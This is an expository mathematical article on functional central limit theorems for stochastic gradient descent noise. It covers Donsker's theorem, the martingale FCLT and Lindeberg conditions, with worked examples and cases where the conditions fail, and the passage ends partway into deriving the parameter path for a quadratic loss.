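# Functional central limit theorems for gradient noise and continuous-time models of stochastic gradient descent

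## Gradient noise, Brownian motion and convergence of whole paths

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It lowers a loss function L, which measures how badly a model fits its data, by moving the model's parameters in small steps against an estimate of the gradient of L. Each estimate comes from a small random sample of the data, so each step has a random error. A functional central limit theorem (FCLT) describes how these errors accumulate. Under suitable conditions, their rescaled running total, viewed as a whole path in time, behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous random path that models a diffusing particle.

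Theorists rely on such theorems when they replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation (a differential equation driven by a random path), which is often easier to analyse than a long chain of discrete steps. The replacement requires several assumptions, any of which real training can violate: past steps do not predict the next error, the errors have finite variance, the steps are small, the number of parameters stays fixed and the run is not too long.

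### From one update to the cumulative noise process

Write x_k for the vector of parameters after k steps. One step of SGD is

x_{k+1} = x_k − η g_k,

where g_k is a random estimate of the gradient ∇L(x_k) and η, the learning rate or step size, is a small positive number. Usually g_k is the average gradient over a batch of b training examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, treat the simplest case, in which every step draws a fresh, independent batch from the data distribution. The batch gradient then equals the true gradient on average. The gradient noise is the difference between the two, ξ_k = g_k − ∇L(x_k), and the update splits into

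x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇L(x_k) − ηξ_k.

Without the last term this is ordinary gradient descent. All the randomness sits in ξ_k.

The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ(x) at parameters x. The diagonal entries of Σ(x) are the variances of the error in each parameter, and the other entries measure how the errors in two parameters vary together. Averaging over a batch of b independent examples divides the noise covariance of a single example by b, because summing b independent terms multiplies the covariance by b, and dividing the sum by b then divides the covariance by b².

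A model with one weight shows why Σ depends on x. Suppose the model predicts an output as w times an input u, where u has a standard normal distribution, and the true output is m times u plus label noise of variance s². If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient noise from one example has variance 2(m − w)² + s². This is the one-weight case of a formula that Corlouer and colleagues derive for deep linear networks, which use only matrix multiplications. The variance grows as w moves away from m. When w equals m, only the label noise contributes, so the gradient noise vanishes if the labels are perfect.

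The noise at step k depends on x_k, which depends on all the earlier noise, so the terms ξ_0, ξ_1, … are generally not independent. However, the expected value of ξ_k given everything that happened before step k is still zero, which makes the terms martingale differences. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) starts from this property. The classical theorem assumes independence, but later versions replace this assumption with the weaker martingale difference property.

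To compare runs at different learning rates, theorists measure training time as t = kη instead of counting steps. A run of length t then takes t/η steps. The gradient part of the update makes roughly the same progress over a given t at any small learning rate, because halving η halves each move and doubles the number of moves. The noise part scales differently, since random errors partly cancel. The object that captures its behaviour is the cumulative noise process

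M_η(t) = √η × (the sum of ξ_k over the first t/η steps).

The factor √η is the only power of η that gives the summed noise a finite, random limit. Suppose the noise terms are uncorrelated and have the same covariance matrix Σ. Their sum over t/η steps has covariance (t/η)Σ, which grows without bound as η shrinks. Multiplying the sum by η, as the SGD update does, gives covariance η² × (t/η)Σ = ηtΣ, which shrinks to zero. Multiplying by √η gives η × (t/η)Σ = tΣ, whatever the learning rate. With noise of variance 1 and η = 0.01, one unit of training time takes 100 steps, and the summed noise has standard deviation 10. With η = 0.0001, it takes 10,000 steps, and the standard deviation is 100. Multiplying by √η makes the standard deviation 1 in both cases, while multiplying by η makes it 0.1 and 0.01, respectively.

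The noise added directly to the parameters by time t is therefore −√η M_η(t), which is small when η is small, although its full effect also depends on how the gradient responds to the displaced parameters. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman likewise note that, at a fixed batch size b, the accumulated noise variance in the unscaled path of the parameters is of order η/b and vanishes as η tends to 0. They multiply the fluctuations by √(b/η) to obtain a random limit. Their scaling differs from the one here only by the factor √b, which removes the batch size from the covariance. Corlouer and colleagues define M_η as above, but they print its covariance as √η tΣ, which has a stray factor √η. The correct value, tΣ, agrees with the condition on accumulated variance that they state immediately afterwards.

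A different central limit argument is often used for the same purpose. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) uses it as a heuristic. A batch gradient is an average over b examples, so it is roughly Gaussian by the ordinary central limit theorem, and SGD resembles a standard numerical scheme for solving a stochastic differential equation. This argument needs large batches. The functional theorem averages over steps rather than over examples within a step, so it can apply even when b = 1 and each error is far from Gaussian.

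### Brownian motion and spaces of paths

Standard Brownian motion, or the Wiener process, is a random continuous path W that starts at zero and has independent increments over non-overlapping time intervals. For s < t, the increment W(t) − W(s) has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t − s. In several dimensions, Brownian motion with covariance matrix Σ has covariance tΣ at time t, which equals the covariance of M_η(t) calculated above. Over a short time δ, a Brownian path typically moves a distance of about √δ, so its average speed is about 1/√δ. This speed grows without bound as δ shrinks, so the path has no well-defined velocity at any moment.

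Defining convergence of paths requires a space of paths and a distance between them. The simplest choice is C, the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, where the distance between two paths is the largest gap between them at any time. M_η is not in C, because it stays constant between updates and jumps at each one. One remedy is to join its values by straight lines. The other is to keep the jumps and work in D, the larger space of functions that are continuous from the right and have a limit from the left at every point.

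In D, the largest gap between two paths is a poor measure of distance. Suppose two paths both jump from 0 to 1, one at time 0.500 and the other at time 0.501. They are almost the same path, but the largest gap between them is 1, and it stays 1 however close the two jump times get, as long as they differ. The Skorokhod metric corrects this by allowing the times of one path to be relabelled. For each continuous, increasing relabelling, it takes the larger of the greatest shift in time and the greatest remaining gap in value, and then minimises over all relabellings. The two paths are then 0.001 apart. *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (Sagitov, 2020) shows that when paths converge in the Skorokhod metric to a continuous path, the largest gap also goes to zero. Since Brownian paths are continuous, the choice between continuous paths in C and paths with jumps in D makes little difference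 to the theorems about them.

### What weak convergence means

A sequence of random paths X_n converges weakly to a random path X if the expected value of f(X_n) converges to the expected value of f(X) for every bounded continuous function f that maps an entire path to a number. "Continuous" means that a small change to the path, in the metric of the space, produces only a small change in the number.

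Weak convergence here means that, as the learning rate falls, the distribution of outcomes over many training runs converges to the distribution of Brownian motion. An individual run does not converge to a particular Brownian path, and the run and the Brownian motion need not even be defined on the same probability space.

The restriction to bounded functions also matters in practice. If a random number equals n² with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, its law converges weakly to a point mass at zero, but its mean is n, which diverges. For the same reason, weak convergence of a noise process does not guarantee convergence of its mean square, or of an average loss when the loss has no upper bound, without additional control of rare large values. The probability of an event converges if the limit has zero probability of lying on the event's boundary, but otherwise it may not.

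### Donsker's theorem

The ordinary central limit theorem describes the sum of n random terms for large n. Whitt's *Stochastic Process Limits* recounts how Erdős and Kac, Doob, Donsker, Prohorov and Skorohod extended this result in the middle of the twentieth century to the first n partial sums taken together. The central result is Donsker's theorem, which Monroe Donsker proved in 1951. Let ξ_1, ξ_2, … be independent random numbers with a common distribution, mean zero and finite variance σ². Let S_k be the sum of the first k of them, and let X_n be the path that takes the value S_k/(σ√n) at time k/n, with straight lines in between. Then X_n converges weakly in C to standard Brownian motion.

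With n = 1/η, the path X_n is the cumulative noise process M_η divided by σ, apart from the linear interpolation between steps. So if the gradient noise were independent and identically distributed across steps, M_η would converge to Brownian motion with covariance matrix Σ. The limit depends on the noise distribution only through Σ, so it is the same even if the noise is skewed or takes only two values.

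The standard proof has two parts. The first shows that the values of X_n at finitely many times converge jointly to those of Brownian motion. For times s < t, X_n(s) and X_n(t) − X_n(s) come from separate blocks of about ns and n(t − s) terms, apart from a negligible remainder due to the straight-line interpolation. The blocks are independent and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to each, so in the limit the two values are independent and normal with variances s and t − s, as for Brownian motion. The same reasoning works for any finite list of times.

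Convergence at every finite list of times does not imply convergence of the whole path. Let U be a random time, uniform between 0 and 1, and let Z_n be a path that is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and total width 2/n, centred at U. The chance that the spike covers a fixed time is at most 2/n, and the chance that it covers any of m fixed times is at most 2m/n. The values of Z_n at any finite list of times therefore converge to zero, but its maximum is 1 for every n. (Sagitov gives a version with the spike at a non-random position close to time zero.) If we add Z_n to Donsker's X_n, the values of the sum at any finite list of times converge to those of Brownian motion, but its maximum converges to a different limit from the maximum of Brownian motion. If the cumulative noise of a training run contained such a spike, logging the noise at a fixed set of checkpoints would almost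 always miss it when n is large.

The second part of the proof uses tightness to rule out such spikes. A family of random paths is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set of paths contains each member of the family with probability greater than 1 − ε. Let w(x, δ) be the largest change in the path x over any time span of length δ or less. For paths in C that start at zero, the family is tight exactly when, for each ε > 0, the probability that w(X_n, δ) exceeds ε goes to zero as first n grows and then δ shrinks. The spikes Z_n violate this condition because, for any δ > 0, w(Z_n, δ) equals 1 once n is large.

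To verify the condition for random sums, Sagitov cuts the unit interval into 1/δ windows of length δ. If the path moves by 3ε within a time δ, then in at least one window it moves by ε or more from its value at the window's start. The movement has the same distribution in every window, so the probability of this is at most 1/δ times the probability for one window. Etemadi's inequality bounds the probability for one window by three times the largest probability that any single rescaled partial sum in it exceeds ε/3. By the central limit theorem, these sums are nearly normal, with a standard deviation of at most √δ. The probability that such a normal variable exceeds ε/3 falls faster than any power of δ as δ shrinks, so it still goes to zero when multiplied by 1/δ. Kolmogorov's inequality, which uses only the variance, would be too weak here. It bounds the probability for one window by δ/ε²,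 and multiplying by 1/δ leaves 1/ε², which does not shrink with δ.

Khoshnevisan (2005), in *Lecture Notes on Donsker's Theorem*, uses a different argument that makes the role of finite variance easier to see. He first truncates the terms, setting to zero any that exceeds a cutoff ν in size, and then recentres them. When the original terms have variance 1, the largest gap between the original and truncated paths has a root-mean-square value of at most twice the square root of E[ξ²; |ξ| > ν], the part of the variance that comes from terms larger than ν. The same bound holds for every n, and it goes to zero as the cutoff rises if the variance is finite. The truncated terms are bounded, so they satisfy exponential tail bounds, from which tightness follows easily. If the variance is infinite, the truncation step fails because no cutoff makes the discarded part small.

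The two parts combine through Prokhorov's theorem, by which every sequence from a tight family has a subsequence that converges weakly. By the first part, the limit of any such subsequence has the same joint distribution as Brownian motion at every finite list of times, and two laws on C that agree in this way are identical. Every subsequence therefore has a further subsequence that converges to Brownian motion, so the whole sequence converges to it. In SGD the noise is a vector, and Whitt (2007) notes in *Proofs of the martingale FCLT* that a vector of paths is tight exactly when each coordinate is, so the one-dimensional tightness argument can be applied to each coordinate. The finite-time part uses the ordinary central limit theorem for vectors.

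### What the path version adds

Weak convergence in a path space is useful in practice because of the continuous mapping theorem. If X_n converges weakly to X, and h is a function of the path that is continuous outside a set of paths that contains X with probability zero, then h(X_n) converges weakly to h(X). One limit theorem for paths therefore gives a limit theorem for every such function.

Choosing h to be the value of the path at time 1 gives back the ordinary central limit theorem. Choosing the maximum gives something new. The maximum is a continuous function, because the maxima of two paths can differ by no more than the largest gap between the paths. The highest level that a rescaled random sum reaches therefore converges in law to the maximum of Brownian motion, for which an exact formula exists. With Φ denoting the standard normal distribution function, the probability that W reaches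 a level b > 0 at some point before time 1 is

2(1 − Φ(b)),

which is twice the probability that W is above b at time 1 itself.

The proportion of time that the path spends above zero is another useful case. It is not a continuous function of the path everywhere, but Brownian motion has probability zero of following a path at which continuity fails. In the limit, the proportion is at most u with probability (2/π) arcsin(√u). A driftless random sum therefore spends more than 90 percent of its time on one side of zero with probability of about 0.41, so a persistent displacement in the accumulated noise is poor evidence of a bias in the gradient estimates.

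These limits depend on the distribution of the terms only through its mean and variance, which is why probabilists also call Donsker's theorem an invariance principle. It lets them work out a limit for the simplest random walk by counting paths, then transfer the answer to every other distribution with mean zero and finite variance.

### A worked example with coin flips

Suppose a model has one parameter x, and half the examples in its data set have loss x while the other half have loss −x. The average loss is zero everywhere, so the true gradient is also zero, but each example has gradient +1 or −1. If SGD draws one example at random per step, the gradient it uses is pure noise, ξ_k = +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the sum of the noise is a simple random walk S_k.

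Suppose we run 100 steps with η = 0.01, which makes one unit of training time, and want the probability that the sum reaches 10 at some step. A sum of 10 corresponds to M_η = √0.01 × 10 = 1 and puts the parameter 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 below its starting value.

The reflection principle gives the exact probability that the walk reaches 10 within 100 coin flips. If a walk reaches 10 but finishes below it, reversing every step after the first visit to 10 produces a walk that finishes above 10. This pairs the two kinds of walk one to one, because every walk that finishes above 10 must pass through 10. The probability of reaching 10 is therefore the probability of finishing at 10 or higher plus the probability of finishing strictly above 10. These are 0.1841 and 0.1356, which add up to 0.320. The Brownian formula gives 2(1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 0.317.

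The same walk can serve as a check on other functions of the path.

| Event in 100 steps | Exact probability | Brownian limit |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is at 10 or higher at step 100 | 0.184 | 0.159 |
| The sum reaches 10 at some step | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| The sum reaches 10 or −10 at some step | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| The joined-up path is above zero at most 10% of the time | 0.219 | 0.205 |

The approximation for the maximum is about ten times as accurate as the one for the final value, even though the maximum looks harder to approximate. After 100 steps the walk has probability 0.048 of being exactly at 10, whereas a normal distribution gives every single value probability zero. The probability in the first row includes all of this 0.048. The reflection formula includes it in only one of its two terms, so most of the error cancels.

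Smaller steps improve the match. With η = 0.0001, 10,000 steps and a level of 100, the error for the maximum falls from 0.0024 to about 0.00002. Smaller steps do not help with quantities that depend on the finest detail of the path, such as the total distance M_η travels up and down. That distance is not a continuous function of the path, so the continuous mapping theorem does not cover it. For the coin-flip walk, the distance is exactly 1/√η per unit of training time, which is 10 in the first run and 100 in the second, and it grows without limit as the learning rate goes to zero.

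## The textbook conditions for cumulative gradient noise to become Brownian

Gradient noise is neither independent across steps nor identically distributed, so the martingale functional central limit theorem applies to it and Donsker's theorem does not. The martingale theorem replaces independence with the weaker requirement that each error has mean zero given the past, and it replaces the common distribution with conditions on the largest error and the accumulated variance.

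### Fresh samples make the noise a martingale difference

At step k, SGD draws a training example X_k and computes the gradient estimate g(X_k, x_k) at the current parameters x_k. Flamand and Brunel (2026), in *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that g(X, x) averages to the true gradient ∇L(x) at every fixed x. The parameters x_k depend only on the starting point and the earlier examples, so X_k is independent of x_k. Given the past, x_k is fixed and g(X_k, x_k) has mean ∇L(x_k), so the gradient noise ξ_k has conditional mean zero. This argument fails when SGD works through a finite data set without replacement, because the next example then depends on which ones have already been used in the epoch.

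The running sum of such terms is a martingale, a process whose expected future value, given the past, equals its present value. Errors at different steps are dependent but uncorrelated. For j < k, the past before step k determines ξ_j, so the conditional expectation of ξ_j ξ_kᵀ given that past is ξ_j times zero. Variances therefore add as they would for independent terms, and √η remains the right scaling.

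### Quadratic variation

The theorem measures accumulated noise by the quadratic variation of M_η, which comes in two versions. The optional version adds up the squared errors that actually occurred:

[M_η](t) = η × (the sum of ξ_k ξ_kᵀ over the first t/η steps).

The predictable version adds up their conditional covariances:

⟨M_η⟩(t) = η × (the sum of Σ(x_k) over the first t/η steps).

Both versions are matrices, and they coincide for the coin-flip noise of the previous section because every squared error equals 1. If the errors are standard normal and η = 0.01, the predictable version at time 1 is exactly 1, while the optional version is an average of 100 squared standard normals, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.14. The difference between the two versions is a martingale, since Σ(x_k) is the conditional mean of ξ_k ξ_kᵀ. Whitt notes that the optional version exists for every martingale,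 whereas the predictable version needs finite second moments.

### The theorem

Whitt takes the statement from the textbook *Markov Processes* by Stewart Ethier and Thomas Kurtz (1986). Let M_n be a sequence of martingales that start at zero, such as M_η with η = 1/n, and let C be a fixed covariance matrix. Then M_n converges weakly to Brownian motion with covariance matrix C if it satisfies either of these sets of conditions:

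- Optional version: for every T, the expected size of the largest jump of M_n up to time T tends to zero, and for every t, [M_n](t) tends in probability to tC.
- Predictable version: M_n has finite variance. For every T, the expected squared size of its largest jump up to time T tends to zero, as does the expected largest jump of ⟨M_n⟩. For every t, ⟨M_n⟩(t) tends in probability to tC.

At step k, M_η jumps by √η ξ_k and ⟨M_η⟩ jumps by ηΣ(x_k). The jump conditions therefore limit how much any one gradient error can contribute. The condition on ⟨M_η⟩ is mild, because the jumps of ⟨M_η⟩ are of order η wherever the noise covariance is bounded.

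The quadratic variation need only converge at each time separately, although the previous section showed that this is not enough for a random path in general. It is enough here because the diagonal entries of the quadratic variation never decrease, so if they are close to the straight line at every point of a fine grid, they are close to it everywhere. The off-diagonal entries can go up and down, but the quadratic variations of M_i, M_j and M_i + M_j determine them, and all three are non-decreasing.

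### The Lindeberg condition

Many papers use a different condition on large errors. The conditional Lindeberg condition requires that, for every ε > 0,

η × (the sum over the first t/η steps of E[|ξ_k|²; |ξ_k| > ε/√η | past]) → 0

in probability. In words, errors large enough to move M_η by more than ε contribute a vanishing share of the total variance.

Rootzén, in *On the Functional Central Limit Theorem for Martingales, II*, proved that if a one-dimensional martingale has ⟨M_n⟩(t) → t, it converges to Brownian motion if and only if the conditional Lindeberg condition holds. The hypotheses of the predictable version of the theorem therefore imply the Lindeberg condition. In the other direction, the largest squared jump is at most ε² plus the sum of all squared jumps bigger than ε, so if the expected value of that sum tends to zero for every ε, the expected largest squared jump does too.

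Rootzén found a similar equivalence for the optional version. Provided that the largest jumps are uniformly integrable (rare huge values contribute little to their mean), a sum over successive steps converges to standard Brownian motion if and only if the sum of its squared terms converges to t. This is useful in experiments because one can compute the sum of squares from a recorded run without knowing Σ, wherever the full gradient is available.

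When the noise has the same distribution at every step and every learning rate, the Lindeberg sum is t × E[|ξ|²; |ξ| > ε/√η]. This tends to zero whenever the variance is finite, for the same reason that Khoshnevisan's truncation works. In SGD the distribution changes with the parameters, so theorists usually assume slightly more. Suppose that the conditional mean of |ξ_k|^p is at most K for some p > 2. The p-th power of the largest jump is at most the sum of the p-th powers of all the jumps, so its expected value up to time t is at most

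(t/η) × η^(p/2) × K = Kt η^(p/2 − 1).

Raising this to the power 2/p bounds the expected squared maximum, by Jensen's inequality:

E[largest squared jump] ≤ (Kt)^(2/p) η^(1 − 2/p).

The bound tends to zero for every p > 2, but slowly when p is close to 2, and it does not shrink when p = 2. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks it by a factor of 10 if p = 4 but only 2.5 if p = 2.5.

### Why the conditions are enough

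As with Donsker's theorem, the proof first shows tightness and then identifies the limit. Rootzén (1983), in *Central Limit Theory for Martingales via Random Change of Time*, gives a short argument for tightness in one dimension. He assumes that the martingale's terms are uniformly small and that their squares add up to almost exactly t by time t. Burkholder's inequality bounds the fourth moment of a martingale's movement by a constant times the expected square of its optional quadratic variation. Over a window of length δ, the quadratic variation is about δ, so the fourth moment is at most a constant times δ², and the probability of moving by ε is at most a constant times δ²/ε⁴. There are 1/δ windows, so the probability of such a movement in any of them is at most a constant times δ/ε⁴, which goes to 0 as δ does. Second moments alone, as in Kolmogorov's inequality, would again give too weak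 a bound.

Rootzén reduces the general case to this one in two steps. He first discards terms above a slowly shrinking cutoff and recentres the rest, which barely changes the path because the largest term tends to zero in probability. He then applies a time change, evaluating the path at the times when its quadratic variation reaches each level, so that the variation grows at unit rate.

Whitt also presents a criterion by David Aldous that uses stopping times, which are random times that an observer can recognise without looking ahead. Paths that stay bounded in probability are tight if their movement in a vanishing interval after any stopping time tends to zero. For a martingale M_n, the expected squared movement over such an interval equals the expected growth of ⟨M_n⟩, which is small if ⟨M_n⟩ is close to a straight line. The spikes Z_n of the previous section fail the criterion, because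 the time when the path reaches 1 is a stopping time, and the path is back at zero 1/n later.

Aldous's criterion allows jumps at unpredictable times, as in Whitt's example of a path that jumps from 0 to 1 at an exponentially distributed time. The limit must be continuous because of the theorem's jump condition.

Now let L be the limit of any convergent subsequence, in one dimension, with ⟨M_n⟩(t) → ct. L is continuous, and it is again a martingale, because the bound on second moments lets conditional means pass to the limit. The same kind of argument gives it quadratic variation ct. Paul Lévy proved that the only such process is Brownian motion. To see why, let φ_t(z) be the expected value of exp(izL(t)), and let Δ be the change in L over a short time h. Then

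exp(izΔ) ≈ 1 + izΔ − z²Δ²/2.

Given the past, Δ has mean zero and Δ² has mean ch, so φ_{t+h}(z) ≈ φ_t(z)(1 − cz²h/2). As h shrinks, this becomes a differential equation whose solution is φ_t(z) = exp(−cz²t/2), the characteristic function of a normal distribution with variance ct. Starting the argument at time s, with the past held fixed, shows that later increments are independent of that past. The cubic and higher terms are negligible because the process is continuous. If it had jumps, they would be as large as the quadratic term.

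### Checking the conditions for SGD

Suppose the gradient ∇L is Lipschitz continuous, Σ(x) is continuous, the noise has a bounded p-th moment for some p > 2 on every bounded region, and all runs start from the same point x_0. Fresh sampling makes M_η a martingale, and the moment bound makes its jumps negligible in the limit. The remaining condition concerns the accumulated variance, which depends on the path the parameters take.

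Flamand and Brunel assume that one constant bounds the noise variance at all parameter values. The one-weight model of the previous section violates this assumption, because its noise variance, 2(m − w)² + s², grows without limit as w moves away from m. The violation matters little over a fixed time span, because one can freeze M_η when the parameters leave a large ball around the path of gradient flow, the differential equation dx/dt = −∇L(x). The frozen process is still a martingale, its variance is bounded, and the probability of leaving the ball tends to zero with η.

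Adding up the SGD updates gives the parameters at time t as the starting point, minus η times the sum of the gradients along the way, minus √η M_η(t). By Doob's inequality, the expected squared maximum of |M_η| up to time T is at most four times the expected trace of ⟨M_η⟩(T), which stays bounded. The noise term √η M_η is therefore of order √η over the whole span. Grönwall's inequality limits how far the gradient can amplify it, by a factor of at most e^(KT), where K is here the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. As η tends to zero, the parameters thus follow the gradient flow x(t) started at x_0, and the predictable variation, which is a Riemann sum, converges:

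⟨M_η⟩(t) → V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σ(x(r)) dr.

This limit is a non-random function of time, but it is generally not a straight line. Whitt states the theorem for a straight line, tC, and notes that the same framework always gives limits with continuous paths and independent Gaussian increments. Rootzén proves the version needed for SGD, in which any continuous, non-random matrix function V can replace tC. The limit of M_η is then the Gaussian process with independent increments whose change from time s to time t has covariance V(t) − V(s). It is a Brownian motion only where Σ is constant along the gradient flow. With one parameter, it is a standard Brownian motion evaluated at time V(t) instead of t. With many parameters, a single time change may not be enough, because the noise can fade in one direction while it grows in another.

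In the one-weight model, gradient flow shrinks the gap m − w from its initial value d to d e^(−t), so

V(t) = d²(1 − e^(−2t)) + s²t.

With d = 1 and perfect labels, V(1) = 0.865 and V(t) approaches 1 as t grows, so the first unit of training time produces 86 percent of all the noise variance. For finite learning rates, the expected value of ⟨M_η⟩(1) follows exactly from the recursion for the squared gap, which is multiplied on average by 1 − 2η + 3η² at each step. This expected value is 0.876 for η = 0.01 and 0.994 for η = 0.1, so the limiting value of 0.865 is about 1 percent too low at the smaller learning rate and about 13 percent too low at the larger one. If the run starts at w = m with imperfect labels, V(t) = s²t and the limit is a true Brownian motion.

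Corlouer and colleagues use a martingale FCLT with a Lindeberg condition to justify a stochastic differential equation for deep linear networks. They split the target matrix into its singular components and track the strength w of each component as it approaches its target value a. For two layers and perfect labels, and assuming that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, the noise in w has a variance per unit time proportional to (a − w)²w². This variance starts near zero, peaks when w is half of a, and vanishes when w reaches a.

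### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose first that the gradient estimates are biased, so that ξ_k has conditional mean β. This adds a drift of √η × (t/η) × β = βt/√η to M_η. With β = 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the drift after one unit of time equals the standard deviation of the accumulated noise at η = 0.01 and is ten times as large at η = 0.0001. M_η therefore has no limit unless one subtracts the drift. The effect on the parameters does not fade as η shrinks, because they follow a gradient flow with ∇L + β in place of ∇L. A bias is harmless only if it shrinks with the learning rate. Rootzén gives a version of the theorem for sums that are close to martingales, which for SGD amounts to requiring a bias much smaller than √η. With a bias of exactly β√η, the limit is Brownian motion with drift βt.

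Rare large errors can prevent convergence to Brownian motion even when every variance is right. Suppose the terms of M_n are independent, each equal to 1 − 1/n with probability 1/n and −1/n otherwise. Each term has mean zero and variance (1/n)(1 − 1/n), so ⟨M_n⟩(t) converges to t, as it would for Brownian motion. Yet M_n converges to a compensated Poisson process, a path that slopes down at rate 1 and jumps up by 1 at random times. The optional quadratic variation converges to the random number of jumps up to time t, not to t itself. The condition on the largest squared jump also fails, because the probability of at least one jump in a unit of time is about 0.63.

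In SGD with η = 0.01, this is the case where one example in 100 has a gradient error of 9.9 and all the others have an error of −0.1. With probability 0.366, a run of 100 steps never draws the rare example, and M_η(1) is then exactly −1, so its distribution is far from normal. With the same data and η = 0.0001, the run has 10,000 steps and draws the rare example about 100 times, and M_η(1) is close to normal. The Brownian limit therefore holds as η → 0 for a fixed data distribution with finite variance, but for the approximation to be accurate, the learning rate must be well below the frequency of the examples that produce the largest errors.

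Rémillard and Vaillancourt (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Martingales-III*, study a family of examples in which large errors become rarer and larger along a single sequence. In one example, the k-th term is +√k or −√k with probability 1/(2k) each, and zero otherwise. The terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Dividing the first n partial sums by √n gives a path whose conditional variances match those of Brownian motion. But for even n, all the terms after n/2 and up to n are zero with probability exactly 1/2, because the product of the factors (k − 1)/k telescopes, and the path is then constant over the second half of the unit interval. In the general family, the k-th term has size k^(α/2) and is non-zero with probability k^(−β). When α > 0 and α − β + 1 > 0, Rémillard and Vaillancourt show that the Lindeberg condition holds exactly when β < 1, in which case the limit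 theorem also holds.

The last condition to drop is that the accumulated variance has a non-random limit. Suppose each run's noise variance is set at the start to 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and then stays fixed. The errors are still martingale differences and the jumps still vanish, but ⟨M_η⟩(t) converges to 0.5t in some runs and 1.5t in others. Each run looks like a Brownian motion, but the collection of runs is a mixture of two Brownian motions with different variances. At time 1 the overall variance is 1, yet |M_η(1)| exceeds 3 with probability 0.0072, compared with 0.0027 for a normal distribution with the same variance. Random initial weights have the same effect. In the one-weight model V(t) depends on the initial gap d, so it differs between runs with different random seeds, and a histogram over seeds need not be Gaussian even if the noise from each fixed starting point is.

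The run itself can also determine the noise level. In an example that Rémillard and Vaillancourt adapt from Hall and Heyde, the i-th term is a fair coin flip Y_i = ±1 multiplied by Y_1 + Y_2/2 + … + Y_{i−1}/(i − 1). This multiplier converges to a random number Z with mean square π²/6, and the first few flips largely determine Z. The rescaled sum of the terms converges to a Brownian motion multiplied by an independent copy of Z.

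Dividing by the noise observed in a run removes the mixture. Rootzén proved that if a martingale's sum of squares converges in probability to a positive random limit, the martingale divided by the square root of that sum is standard normal in the limit. The proof requires the martingales for different n to share a nested history, in addition to control of the largest jump.

### Weaker conditions

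*Central limit theorems for martingales-I* (Rémillard and Vaillancourt, 2023) removes the requirements of nested histories and convergence in probability. The predictable variation A_n need only converge in distribution, jointly at any finite set of times, to a continuous random clock A. The largest jump must also tend to zero in probability, the mean of A_n must converge to the mean of A, and the clocks must grow without bound over time. In several dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of A must vanish. Under one further condition, each coordinate of the limit is a Brownian motion W run on its own clock A, with W independent of A.

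That further condition ensures the independence. It requires a second sequence of martingales B_n such that B_n and A_n converge jointly to B and A, where B is a Brownian motion whose path determines A. The predictable covariation between M_n and B_n must also tend to zero. Finding B_n is often the hardest part of applying the theorem.

The weaker conditions add little for SGD from a fixed starting point, because V(t) is not random and the textbook version already applies. They are useful for experiments that draw new initial weights for every learning rate. The clocks of these runs converge in distribution but not in probability, because they do not all approach a common random clock.

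In the third part of the series, Rémillard and Vaillancourt allow the clock to jump. In one example, there are n steps per unit of time, and each step adds a normal error whose variance is an independent gamma variable with mean 1/n. Most of these variances are tiny and a few are not, so the total variance grows in bursts. The limit is a Brownian motion run on a gamma clock, which advances only by jumps. At time 1 it has a Laplace distribution, whose kurtosis is 6, twice that of a normal distribution.

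### Data with memory

Some training data arrive in a dependent stream, such as successive states of a simulated environment. If the data form a Markov chain Z_k, the noise at fixed parameters is f(Z_k) for some function f with long-run mean zero. Its mean given the past is usually not zero, because the last state helps to predict the next one, so the martingale theorem does not apply directly. The standard remedy is to solve the Poisson equation

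h(z) − E[h(Z_{k+1}) | Z_k = z] = f(z)

for a function h. Write Ph(z) for the conditional expectation in this equation. Then

f(Z_k) = [h(Z_k) − Ph(Z_{k−1})] + [Ph(Z_{k−1}) − Ph(Z_k)].

The first bracket is a martingale difference. The second telescopes when summed over the run, leaving Ph at the first state minus Ph at the last. If h is bounded, so is this difference, and its product with √η goes to zero as η → 0.

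For instance, let the noise Z_k be +1 or −1 and repeat its previous value with probability 0.9. Then h(z) = 5z, and the martingale difference is 5Z_k − 4Z_{k−1}, which is ±1 when the value repeats and ±9 when it flips. Its variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, so the cumulative noise converges to a Brownian motion with variance 9 per unit of time, although each error has variance 1. Estimating Σ from single steps would therefore understate the accumulated noise variance by a factor of nine.

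The parameters move during training, so f and h change from step to step. If h depends smoothly on the parameters, each update changes it by order η. This adds a total of order √η × (t/η) × η = t√η to the remainder, and this total also vanishes. The method does not require the data to settle into a stationary distribution. Rémillard and Vaillancourt apply it to the time integral of a function of Brownian motion, which never settles into one. They add a bounded term that turns the integral into a martingale, and the limit is a Brownian motion run on a random clock proportional to the original path's local time at zero.

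## From the path of the noise to the path of the parameters

Gradient noise at one step displaces the parameters, which changes the gradients at later steps, so later updates shrink or amplify the displacement. A limit theorem for the parameter path has to combine the limit of M_η with this feedback.

### A quadratic loss

Suppose that L(x) = ½(x − x*)ᵀA(x − x*), where x* is the minimum and A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Let x(t) be the parameters after t/η steps, held constant between updates. Adding up the updates gives

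x(t) = x_0 − ∫₀ᵗ A(x(s) − x*) ds − √η M_η(t)

at the end of every step. The gradient flow x̄(t) from the same starting point satisfies this equation without the last term. Subtracting the two equations and dividing by √η gives an equation for the rescaled deviation U_η = (x − x̄)/√η:

U_η(t) = −M_η(t) − ∫₀ᵗ A U_η(s) ds.

Between updates the equation has an error of order √η, which vanishes in the limit.

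For any noise path m, the equation u(t) = m(t) − ∫₀ᵗ A u(s) ds has exactly one solution,

u(t) = m(t) − ∫₀ᵗ A e^{−A(t−s)} m(s) ds.

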